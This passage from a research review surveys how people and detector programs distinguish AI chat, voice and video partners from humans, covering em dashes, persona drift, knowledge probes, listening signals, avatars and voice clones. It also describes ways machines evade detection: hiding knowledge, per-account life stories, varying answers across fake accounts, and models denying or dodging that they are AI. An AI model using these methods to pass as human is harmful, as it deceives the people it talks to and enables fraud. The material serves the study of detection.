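- Extra training on replies from the platform helped some models but made others easier to detect.

Choosing the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies again made them harder to detect, but the program was still right 70% to 80% of the time. An unbiased judge who is right 75% of the time from a single sentence has a d′ of about 1.35. Unlike a person in a chat, the program had learned from many labelled replies.

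Tuning largely removed the differences in hashtags and emojis. Average word length then became the most useful feature on all three platforms, mainly because other differences had shrunk. A reply's hostility remained important on X and Reddit, and some differences in emotional language persisted on all three platforms. Pagan and colleagues conclude that feeling is harder to imitate than form. That is plausible for the models they tested, but most were small, and the newest systems may do better.

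The study also supports the idea that assistant training creates recognisable habits. The replies hardest to detect generally came from models not trained to follow instructions. Size did not help, as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no more convincing than some models with about 8 billion.

Pagan and colleagues emphasise a trade-off in which the replies that best avoided detection were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. This matters to researchers who want to simulate particular people, but it gives little protection against deception, because someone talking to a stranger doesn't know what the real person would have said and will accept any sensible reply.

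*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) extends this line of research to posts in German as well as English. It starts from the hypothesis that extra training on social media posts makes a model's writing more authentic but leaves detectable differences. Pagan and colleagues got mixed results from such training, which gives some reason to doubt that it makes the writing more authentic.

### How the em dash became a cue

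Within a few years, the em dash went from a minor punctuation mark to supposed proof of AI authorship. Czuma (2026) points out in *Em-ergence of the em-dash* that a person usually needs a shortcut, a menu or an autocorrect rule to type one, while a model can produce it as easily as a comma.

The em dash was not always a cue for machine writing. In a study by Russell and colleagues published in January 2025, the summary of readers' clues describes AI text as avoiding dashes, and one reader cited dashes as evidence of a human author. By early 2026, Freeburg could describe thousands of online discussions in which people treated the em dash as a sign of AI.

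For a while, users had trouble stopping ChatGPT from using em dashes. When Freeburg told GPT-4.1 not to use them, its rate fell from 11.5 to 3.9 per 1,000 words, still slightly above the average for his human essayists. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would obey such a request. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes* notes that ChatGPT had previously ignored the instruction. According to Digital Trends, users had to put the request in their saved settings, because asking in an ordinary message might not work. A few months later, Freeburg found that GPT-5.4 used few em dashes by default and none when told to avoid them.

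Meanwhile, em dashes were spreading through text published under people's names:

| Text | Measure | Before 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion sections of medical preprints | Share with at least one | about 4% | 8.0% | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| Press releases from members of the US Congress | Number per 1,000 characters | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | no figure |
| Web pages published since ChatGPT's release | Number per 10,000 words | 4.2 to 5.8 | 4.6 to 5.3 | 6.3 to 8.6 | 11.2 |
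| Leading Substack newsletters | Number per 1,000 words | about 1 (before ChatGPT) | no figure | no figure | nearly 5 |

The preprint figures come from Czuma's first study, and the congressional figures come from Czuma's *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026). The web figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, and the newsletter figures come from *AI-Generated Substacks?* (Brewster, 2026).

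The most likely explanation is that more people were using AI to write or edit, but these counts can't prove it. Czuma found that the same congressional offices used more dashes in 2025 than in 2024, so new offices alone can't explain the rise. But staff in those offices may have changed when a new Congress began in January 2025. He calls the result exploratory because one of his planned checks on the data failed.

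Counting em dashes can also mislead. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, found that some apparent changes came from how old volumes were scanned. Authors had also switched from two hyphens to a proper dash. The combined rate for all forms of dash stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 tokens.

Publicity had a quicker effect on the word "delve". In March and April 2024, researchers drew attention to it and other words common in ChatGPT's writing. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that several of these words began to decline in scientific abstracts that April. This was before the May release of GPT-4o, which others had credited with the decline. Geng and Trotta think authors had started removing words that might make readers suspicious. "Significant", which is also common in ChatGPT's writing, kept becoming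 more frequent, probably because it is too ordinary to attract attention.

Some people have started using chatbots' vocabulary in speech. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the use of "delve" and similar words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in a sample of 740,000 hours of podcasts, and a separate analysis of unscripted podcasts found the same trend. A word can therefore lose its value as a cue because people start using it, even if models keep using it too.

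The em dash is becoming a less reliable sign of AI writing, because some newer models use it less and it is more common in text published under people's names. Before ChatGPT, about 4% of medical preprints had an em dash in the discussion section, and a reader who took the dash as a sign of AI would have wrongly suspected all of them. In 2025, the same reader would have suspected a fifth of preprints, including those by authors who had always liked dashes. One such writer complains in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already Use It* (2026) that readers keep telling him his posts sound like AI. He argues that they should look for a change from how someone used to write. That is reasonable advice for readers who know the author, but someone chatting with a stranger has no earlier writing to compare, and a program can replace every dash with a comma before sending a message.

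## Consistency, knowledge and personal experience

Keeping a life story consistent takes more work than removing em dashes, because a conversation partner who mentions a sister should still have one days later. A judge can also consider how much the partner knows, and whether they talk about their body, home and work like someone who has them.

### Three kinds of consistency

| Kind of consistency | What can expose a machine | Who can notice |
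|---|---|---|
| Agreement within one conversation | It contradicts an earlier answer | The person talking to it |
| Stability of a character over days | Its past, tastes or manner change from one chat to the next | Someone who keeps in touch with it |
| Sameness across many conversations | It tells different people the same anecdote | Someone who sees many conversations, such as a forum moderator |

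A machine can give itself away with answers that are too inconsistent or too alike, and fixing one fault can make the other worse. If a developer varies a model's answers so that two strangers comparing notes won't find the same anecdote, the model may contradict itself more often. The developer can avoid this by giving each account its own written life story, much as Westwood's survey-taking program did for its imaginary respondents.

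Chat programs once had trouble remembering what the other person had just told them. As late as 2007, the sponsor of the Loebner Prize screened entries partly with questions about earlier parts of the same conversation. A language model seldom fails such questions in a short chat because it processes the whole text each time it replies. People contradict themselves when they forget what they said, exaggerate or change their minds, so a contradiction is weak evidence of a machine. Finnish judges who relied on consistency with earlier answers did no better than guessing.

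### How a character drifts

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the character it started with. In a long conversation, the prompt describing the character becomes a small part of the text the model works from, and habits from its training may start to show, such as offering helpful lists while playing a bored teenager.

*SPASM* (2026) describes a way to measure this. Researchers put the same questions to a model at set points in a conversation, for example about its character's goals in life. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which can be pictured as an arrow. The drift is the cosine distance between a later answer and the first one:

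drift = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two arrows. The drift is 0 when they point the same way and grows as θ increases. Adding up the drift over the conversation gives a single score for comparing models.

The score doesn't exactly match what a judge would notice. "I've never had a dog" and "I had a dog once" are about the same subject, so software may rate them as similar, but a person would spot the contradiction at once. A human who became tired or bored would also score above 0.

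Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models in conversations on personal themes. Larger models drifted more, and giving a model a persona did not necessarily keep it stable.

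That seems to conflict with the performance of GPT-5, which kept up a persona well enough to win most of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. One explanation is that it wrote so little that it had few chances to drift out of character. If it sent half of the 22 messages in a typical conversation and kept them as short as instructed, it wrote perhaps 60 words in 15 minutes.

A model's consistency also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports measurements of the internal activity of three open models during long conversations. The models began as ordinary assistants. They drifted from the assistant's manner most often in conversations about therapy or philosophy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding. An undisguised chatbot may therefore become harder to recognise during a long emotional conversation. If a model is playing a human character,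 however, slipping back into the assistant's manner would expose it.

A judge may be able to encourage a model to drop its persona by asking it to do a task. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) distinguishes interviews about a character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?", from conversations based on real users' requests to language models. The requests are harder because the model has to carry them out while staying in character. Asking a supposed plumber to help with a cover letter may therefore reveal more than asking about plumbing.

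Developers can try to reduce drift by repeating the persona prompt as the conversation grows, or by storing facts about the character and looking them up before each reply. They can also train the model to be the character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes an argument that the usual "assistant" is a vaguely defined fictional character, and that a model left without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. If so, a model trained to be one particular person should drift towards that person.

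Keeping a character consistent for days also requires memory. A model can't access Monday's conversation on Thursday unless software supplies the messages or a summary of them. In the romance-baiting study, people trusted a language model more than human operators after days of contact. This is only indirect evidence that the model stayed consistent, since people may overlook or forgive a partner's mistakes. An inconsistent story doesn't prove that the writer is a machine, because several people can take turns running one fraudulent account.

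The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad takes the idea much further in *The Turing Test (draft)*, imagining a pen pal who emails someone for a lifetime without giving cause for doubt. He argues that if the pen pal turned out to be a machine, that would be no reason to conclude that it had understood nothing. As a test of detection, his version is much stricter than a five-minute game, because a single suspicious email in decades could end it.

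### The same answer to everyone

A model that is perfectly consistent within each conversation can still be recognisable as a machine because it gives everyone the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that responses to open-ended requests are strikingly similar, both across repeated attempts by one language model and between different models. It reported that responses to its best-known example, "Write a metaphor involving time", fell into two groups.

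Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example and did not find two groups, whether they plotted the answers, ran clustering software or labelled what each answer compared time to. They also objected to the study's use of answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline for similarity. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, and this accounted for much but not all of the reported similarity. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

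Similar answers help identify a machine only if the models' answers are more alike than different people's answers to the same question, and neither comparison establishes this. Most people asked how their day is going will also say something like "fine".

Suppose that a model, asked for its daughter's name, says "Maya" in 30% of conversations, while 2% of people would. A moderator who reads 50 of the machine's conversations can expect about 15 Mayas, compared with one among 50 people. Someone in a single conversation hears an ordinary name and has no reason to be suspicious. But if the moderator makes the pattern public, that person can use it too. When 10% of partners are machines, the chance that one who says "Maya" is a machine is:

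(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 63%

The models' fondness for the names Emily and Sarah, which one of Russell and colleagues' readers noticed, is a real habit of this kind.

Sameness is fairly easy to reduce. *Artificial Hivemind* called for changes to training, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts alone reliably made answers more diverse. Someone running a hundred fake accounts could give each a different prompt that includes a name for the daughter.

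### From knowing too little to knowing too much

For decades, chat programs contained almost no knowledge, and their makers' main problem was hiding this. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. Ten judges with no special expertise in computing talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each.

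The rules protected the programs. Each program or person discussed a single topic, and judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Judges ranked everyone from least to most human and drew a line between the machines and the people. They placed the programs correctly in 52 of 60 verdicts. Cynthia Clay, a real person whose topic was Shakespeare, had less luck. Three of the ten judges took her for a machine, at least one of them because "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". (Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted only two judges who mistook a person for a machine.)

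In 1991, some judges took extensive knowledge as a sign of a machine, but it didn't indicate one. The programs produced many of their replies by reworking the judge's own words, and none of them could have discussed Shakespeare as Clay did. The judges also knew from their instructions that at least two participants were human. Exactly two were, so a judge who followed the rules and called Clay a machine had to call at least one program human.

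The winning program, written by Joseph Weintraub, fooled five judges. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so a reply that made no sense could pass as whimsy. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, whose replies could also be unresponsive or irrelevant. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the result by proposing a typewriter with no computer attached as a perfect model of a patient who never responds.

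When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, although the rules forbade judges from doing this. More than thirty years later, typing nonsense was among the most successful approaches in Jones and Bergen's games, where judges could ask whatever they liked.

Other programs used a character's age to excuse their ignorance. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes an Australian entry from the late 1990s that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The best-known example is Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, described that age as "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Judges could also forgive the boy's mistakes in English because it was his second language.

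In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, a third of 30 judges took Goostman for a human after five-minute chats. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, declared that it had passed the Turing test because it had reached the 30% threshold he attributed to Turing. Critics replied that its jokes and changes of subject hid a lack of intelligence. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4." A 13-year-old would know the answer in any language, so the persona's age and limited English could excuse its mistakes only when judges didn't probe with questions like this.

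Language models, by contrast, can give themselves away by knowing too much. Bergen notes in UC San Diego's account that AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so a model posing as a person has to hide what it knows. GPT-4.5's teenage persona gave it much the same excuse as Goostman's, but GPT-4.5 used it to say less than it could. Judges in those games who took ignorance as a sign of a person were usually right, but a model with the right instructions can exploit that assumption.

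Breadth of knowledge is a better cue than depth. Suppose one person in 20 can answer a hard question about Shakespeare, and the same is true of plumbing and Portuguese grammar. If the three kinds of knowledge are unrelated, only one person in 8,000 can answer all three questions (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). A judge who asks only about Shakespeare will suspect every Shakespeare scholar of being a machine. Asking all three questions avoids almost all such mistakes, provided that people can't look up the answers.

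A machine can defeat the test by saying "no idea" to at least one question, but its later answers must be consistent with that ignorance. A judge can check this by returning to the subject indirectly, since a character who has never heard of Shakespeare's sonnets shouldn't recognise a line from one ten minutes later.

### Questions meant to expose a chatbot

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers tried to find a single question that would separate any person from any machine. In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) proposed some questions that were easy for people but hard for language models, and others that were hard for people but easy for models. They tested several models and ten people, and each person answered ten questions of every type. People had 10 seconds per question, or 30 for tasks with pictures made of typed characters, to stop them looking up answers or using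 a calculator.

| Task | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to write a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a 30-character string | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Spell a word after swapping its letters by a rule | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Count the islands on a small map | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Choose the typed pictures that show a given thing | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| List a large category or recall an obscure fact | 6% | 99% | not tested |
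| Multiply two four-digit numbers, to within 10% | 2% | 99% | not tested |

On those figures, if 10% of partners were machines running plain GPT-4, a correct answer to a single letter-counting question would lower the chance that a partner was a machine to about 2%, and a wrong answer would make it almost certain that the partner was one. But if the machine could write and run a program, a correct answer would not be evidence that the partner was human. Tasks that machines do better than people were also easy to defeat, because a model posing as a person could claim not to know all 50 state capitals. Wang and colleagues expected their questions to stop working as models improved.

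Counting letters is hard for a language model because software first divides the text into tokens, which are often several letters long. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) explains that GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model has to learn from other text how each token is spelt, and the same word may consist of different tokens when it has a capital letter or follows a space.

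The question "How many Rs are in strawberry?" became a popular joke in 2024 and then lost most of its value as a test. Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that the leading models answered it correctly when asked directly, but that a misspelling or an invented word could still cause mistakes. They also found signs that developers had trained models on the question itself. A month later, however, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025) reported that the old mistake persisted. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many Rs* reported that after ChatGPT's makers announced it could handle "strawberry", users switched to "cranberry" and it failed again. In June 2026, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview repeatedly counted Ps in the word "Google", which has none.

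These are individual mistakes, often collected by people who were looking for them, so they don't give an error rate. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates for eight open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Models with at least 27 billion parameters mostly scored 90% or more on simple tasks such as counting the characters in a string. But they nearly always failed to copy out the text between two numbered positions in a long document, such as the 1,200th and 1,230th characters. The best model was right 6.75% of the time. This task wouldn't help someone tell a machine from a person in a chat, because hardly anyone could do it without a computer.

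TechRadar also tested common sense by asking whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended walking, but Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car has to be there. Grok added that the question had become a popular test, which may partly explain its answer.

Many of the old weaknesses have disappeared. *Unveiling Security, Privacy, and Ethical Concerns of ChatGPT* (2023) recommended questions on subjects including logic, mathematics, coding and spelling, but a wrong answer in mathematics is now more likely to come from a person. Models can also read the distorted text and identify the images in ordinary CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) therefore proposes using pictures made of typed characters, the only kind of task in the table that GPT-4 could not solve by writing a program.

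### Fear on a rock face

Questions about experience may stay useful for longer as models improve, because a better model still has no body. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers asked whatever they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed as a climber in most areas, but its answers about bodily experience revealed that it was a machine. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila, 2025) adds that it used climbing slang and knowledge convincingly but was weak when discussing fear and the discipline of training.

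It was a pilot study of one model, and the weakness has at least three possible explanations. The model may have lacked something that only a body can provide. Its training data may have included too little writing by climbers about being afraid. Or the data may have included plenty, but training the model as an assistant made it write in a calm, orderly way that doesn't suit fear.

An example from a later game with programmers fits the last explanation. The judge asked what the witnesses did when they got stuck. The machine listed sensible steps, from checking the error messages to asking colleagues. The person began with "It depends on the problem" and mentioned asking a colleague who would probably know. The judge chose correctly, because the machine's answer read like a list and the person's was less straightforward. But the person's answer required only experience that a model could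 read about, and a prompt could ask for the same vagueness.

The philosophical case for a lasting limit on machines' ability to pass as human is older than language models. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that a machine able to pass his test would be intelligent, but doubted that anyone could build one. He argued that people's answers depend on countless unconscious associations formed by living in the world with a human body. A judge could draw these out by asking, for instance, which of two made-up words sounds more like a disease. *Peeking Behind the Screen* concludes that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass.

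French later revised this assessment because huge amounts of data had become available. People's writing contains traces of their associations, and a model can learn from these without having the experiences. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he recommended building computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

The text games are also evidence against a lasting limit, because asking about human experiences did little to help Jones and Bergen's judges. Far fewer people have written about fear on a rock face than about love or bad weather. If missing text is the cause, models should take longest to catch up on the experiences of small communities that write little. Training a model on climbers' diaries and repeating the test would help settle whether this is right. If climbers could still pick out the machine by its account of fear, French's original argument would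 look stronger.

Experience also gives people facts that nobody has written down. A climber can ask another member of the same gym which hold came loose last week. General text about climbing doesn't contain the answer, though a machine could get it from a member who posted about it or from a camera on the wall. The machine could also say that it wasn't there last week, as many real members would.

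## Voice and video calls

On a phone or video call, a machine has to produce a voice, and sometimes a face, while the conversation is going on. Both give a judge cues that text lacks:

| Cue | What people usually do | What might suggest a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, rhythm and stress | Vary them with meaning and mood | A regular rhythm, flat pitch or emphasis on the wrong word |
| Breathing and mouth noises | Make them without noticing | Unusually clean sound |
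| Fillers, such as "um" | Use them while thinking | Long, fluent answers without any |
| Listening signals, such as "mm-hm" | Make them while the other person talks | Silence until the other person finishes |
| Interruptions | Sometimes cut in, and sometimes talk on when others do | Never cutting in, and stopping at the slightest sound |
| Lip movement | Matches the sounds | Lips that lag behind the words, or teeth that warp |
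| Expression and head movement | React to what the other person says | A smile at the wrong moment, or constant nodding |
| Gaze | Moves away and back | A fixed stare or restless eyes |

Robotic tone and odd intonation have become less reliable cues. Both were common in early synthetic voices, but according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), the best current voices often sound natural to untrained listeners.

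### Chains and single models

Most voice systems in practical use chain together a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). This is the slower of the two designs described earlier. The other, a speech-to-speech model, works with sound directly.

A chain loses whatever the transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice. If a caller learns that a flight is cancelled and groans "Oh, great", the language model receives the same two words as it would from a delighted caller. Transcription errors also reach the language model. Jung and Choi (2026) found in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* that one wrong character in a Korean transcript could change the question and spoil the answer.

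A single model can, in principle, detect the groan and reply in a sympathetic tone. It may also sound more natural. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) compared speech translation systems and found that, when translating out of English, the single models scored 4.32 and 3.65 for naturalness, while the chains scored 2.66 and 2.41. The gap was smaller for translation into English, and translation is a different task from conversation.

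A model that has access to a speaker's tone doesn't necessarily use it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested four models that take speech directly as input and answer in text. On clips from television shows, a chain given only the transcript recognised sarcasm 60% of the time. The four models scored between 53% and 68%, and only Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was clearly better than the chain. Ultravox often made the same mistakes as a chain built on the same language model, apparently because it was turning the speech into text internally. A cheerful reply to a sarcastic remark could therefore come from either design, or from a person who missed the sarcasm.

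Mishearing on a noisy line is also a poor guide to whether the system is a chain or a single model. Billa's chains handled loud background chatter better than the single models did, but Jung and Choi found the opposite for noisy Korean speech.

### The speech-to-speech Turing test

For *Human or Machine?*, 28 people from 10 countries and regions talked to nine speech-to-speech systems in a recording studio. The researchers gave some systems a role, such as the speaker's mother hearing about a bad exam result, and told some to sound as human as possible. They also collected conversations between people on the same topics.

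In an online game, 397 listeners then heard recordings of 20 to 60 seconds in Chinese or English and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. They earned points and a place on a leaderboard for correct answers. They had made 2,968 judgements by mid-September 2025, so the results describe the systems of that time.

| Second speaker | Judged human, Chinese | Judged human, English |
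|---|---|---|
| People | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Spark-TTS, reading a script | 36.6% | 25.6% |
| Nari Dia, reading a script | not tested | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 25.9% |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 | 16.4% | 6.7% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | 14.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 19.0% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 11.0% | 30.8% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not tested | 22.9% |

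Every system scored below the researchers' pass mark of 50%, and further below the scores for real people, which are the fairer comparison in a two-party test.

The Chinese results deserve much more weight than the English ones. Listeners recognised 70.3% of the human speakers across both languages, almost the same as the figure for Chinese alone. If both figures come from the same judgements, only about 15 judgements of human speakers (about 2%) can have been in English. Each system's score rests on nine recordings per language, so small differences between systems mean little.

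The two script readers in the table were a control. The researchers used transcripts of human conversations, lightly edited by ChatGPT, and new scripts that GPT-4o wrote with fillers and interjections. Text-to-speech programs read both speakers' parts in copies of the participants' voices. The researchers then added background noise and gaps of about 0.2 seconds between turns.

Overall, listeners judged the nine systems to be human 16% of the time, the script readers 36% and people 70%. That gives a d′ of 1.5 for telling the systems from people and 0.9 for telling the script readers from people. Listeners could therefore often detect synthetic voices even when the words were humanlike. The systems, which generated their own replies, were judged human much less often than the script readers, so their voices were probably not the only cue. The comparison can't show how much of this difference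 was due to content, because the script readers also used different voice software.

Thirty-six graduate students rated recordings on 18 features to find out what revealed the systems as machines. The systems were close to people in remembering what the other speaker had said, in logic and in pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, rarely used fillers or vague words such as "probably", and showed little emotion in their voices. They also agreed and apologised too much. One answered a plan to spend five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

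These ratings are weaker evidence than they look because three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed them and changed 29%, by an average of two points on a five-point scale. The final scores may therefore partly reflect how the experts expected a machine to sound.

The researchers had also removed several possible tells by evening out the gaps between turns, cutting many human conversations with interruptions, and dropping conversations in which a system said what it was. The systems might have been even easier to recognise on a live call, where a judge would have those cues and could also ask questions.

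Listeners with the most AI experience were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those with the least. Younger listeners also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. But about two thirds of the recordings they judged had a machine as the second speaker, so always answering "machine" would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the least experienced group was. Experienced listeners may have been better at telling machines from people, or they may have been more inclined to answer "machine".

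### Newer voice systems in live conversation

Later systems can listen while they speak, which lets them interrupt and signal that they are listening. In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of these systems, including four recent commercial ones: GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime. They used recorded and synthetic speech to create moments that called for a particular reaction.

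The commercial systems gave a listening signal at only 0.2% to 3.8% of the moments that called for one. They interrupted in at most 8.8% of the cases where they should have, such as when the speaker was in danger. When someone interrupted them, they always stopped, usually after about two seconds. They also fell silent in 28% to 43% of the cases where they should have kept talking, such as when the other person had only murmured encouragement.

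A judge could look for these habits by telling a long story and listening for an "mm-hm", or by murmuring "right" while the partner is talking and noticing whether the partner stops. Dong and colleagues did not test whether this works. A single silence is weak evidence, because some people are quiet listeners and a poor connection can cut out a murmur.

Developers are already working on listening signals. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model trained to make these signals, made them at 31% of the right moments. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (2026) describes an added component that lets a developer choose how often a model makes the signals. Its normal setting matches the human rate.

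People seldom give callers this kind of test. In *RealityTest*, the UK AI Security Institute asked participants what they would say to find out whether a partner was an AI. Only 4.5% of those who answered aloud asked the partner to do something a machine might find hard, compared with 14.5% of those who typed. Asking directly was more common, but six speech models disclosed that they were AI only 10% to 57% of the time when asked, even without instructions to hide it. A caller who dodges the question or claims to be human could therefore still be a machine.

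### Live video avatars

For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, released in June 2026, researchers put 200 people on video calls of about ten minutes or more with an avatar, a computer-generated face and voice controlled by a language model. The avatars used faces from the companies Tavus and HeyGen and had instructions to act human while they chatted, interviewed the participant for a teaching job, planned a party or made up a story.

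Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, and another 13% said within 30 seconds. Only 1% said they had not realised at all. The cues they mentioned most often were:

| Cue | Share of the cues mentioned |
|---|---|
| Unnatural movement | 18.0% |
| Tone or pattern of the voice | 16.1% |
| Facial expression | 11.3% |
| Looking too perfect | 11.1% |
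| Lips out of step with the words | 9.5% |
| Slow replies | 6.6% |
| Head bobbing | 6.6% |

The 80.5% figure is probably too high. The researchers first told participants that their partner had been an AI, then asked how long it had taken them to realise, "if at all". Someone who had felt vaguely uneasy could easily remember that as knowing, and few people like to admit that a machine fooled them. One participant chose "over 5 minutes" but also wrote that the mouth and face had given the avatar away from the beginning.

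Every partner was an AI, so the study could not measure how often people mistake a human for an AI (the false-alarm rate). A stronger test would include human partners and ask participants to judge each partner before revealing which were AIs.

Many participants probably noticed that they weren't talking to a person, because the avatars had obvious faults. The avatars took 3.8 seconds to reply on average and spoke at about 153 words a minute, compared with 104 for the participants. They also couldn't hang up, so some calls ended in a long series of goodbyes. Yet participants most often rated the face, the voice and the conversation "quite realistic", which makes it less likely that nearly everyone recognised the avatar at once.

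Participants said much more about faces and voices than about words, although the words held strong evidence. The best detection program tested on transcripts had an error rate of 8% on the HeyGen avatars. The best program for sound had an error rate of 23%, and the programs for video did worse.

Recorded video allows a fairer comparison, because judges can see a real person too. *Avatar V* (2026) showed judges a generated video beside a real recording of the same person. Judges picked the real one 77.8% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. In 61.1% of cases, at least one of three judges chose wrongly, which implies that two or more of the three were wrong in at most about 6% of cases. A video made in advance avoids the hardest part of a live call, which is reacting to someone.

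Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026), in *AVTR-1*, explain that a live avatar must keep its face in time with a voice that often comes from a separate program, and must cope with interruptions. Older systems move the face to match only the avatar's own speech, so the face doesn't react to the other speaker while the avatar is listening. The face in AVTR-1 responds to both speakers' voices. *Conversational Human Audio-visual Talking Dialogue Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach to generated conversations. Its 60 raters preferred the results to those of earlier systems, which had visible faults around the mouth.

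In July 2026, *Vidu S1* (2026) reported that raters preferred its real-time avatar to HeyGen's and two others, partly for its movement and lip synchronisation. Movement was the main complaint in the DeepSpeak-Agentic calls, so it may already be a weaker cue. But raters can prefer one avatar to another and still recognise both as machines. None of these newer studies tested whether people on a live call could tell an avatar from a person.

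### Is it a machine, and is it the person I know?

In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software, which copies a particular person's voice from a sample of their speech.

Someone who hears a familiar voice on the phone has to decide both whether a machine is producing it and whether the caller is the person it sounds like. One answer doesn't determine the other. In 2025, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, had an AI clone present his prepared remarks on the company's earnings, so the speaker was artificial but the message was his. A human fraudster, by contrast, can use software to sound like someone else.

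*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested listeners with clones of 220 people's voices. In the first experiment, 300 listeners heard single clips, averaging about five seconds, and said whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech.

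Later studies give little reason to expect people to do better. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners tended to call clones human, although clones did not seem more human than real voices overall. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than guessing. They relied on hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which current software can imitate. Brief training may not help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

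In a test of identity, Barrington and colleagues played 304 other listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. The typical listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, 83% of pairs of a person and their voice clone, and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in November 2026, with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and different cloning software:

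| Pair of recordings | Judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| One person, two real recordings | 69% |
| A person and their clone | 59% |
| Two people of similar age and background, same gender | 26% |

The 59% is best compared with the result for genuine pairs, 31% of which listeners also rejected. Voices vary with mood, microphone and occasion, and Tang and Groh took the real recordings from different interviews and podcasts. Listeners accepted clones only 10 percentage points less often than they accepted the real person.

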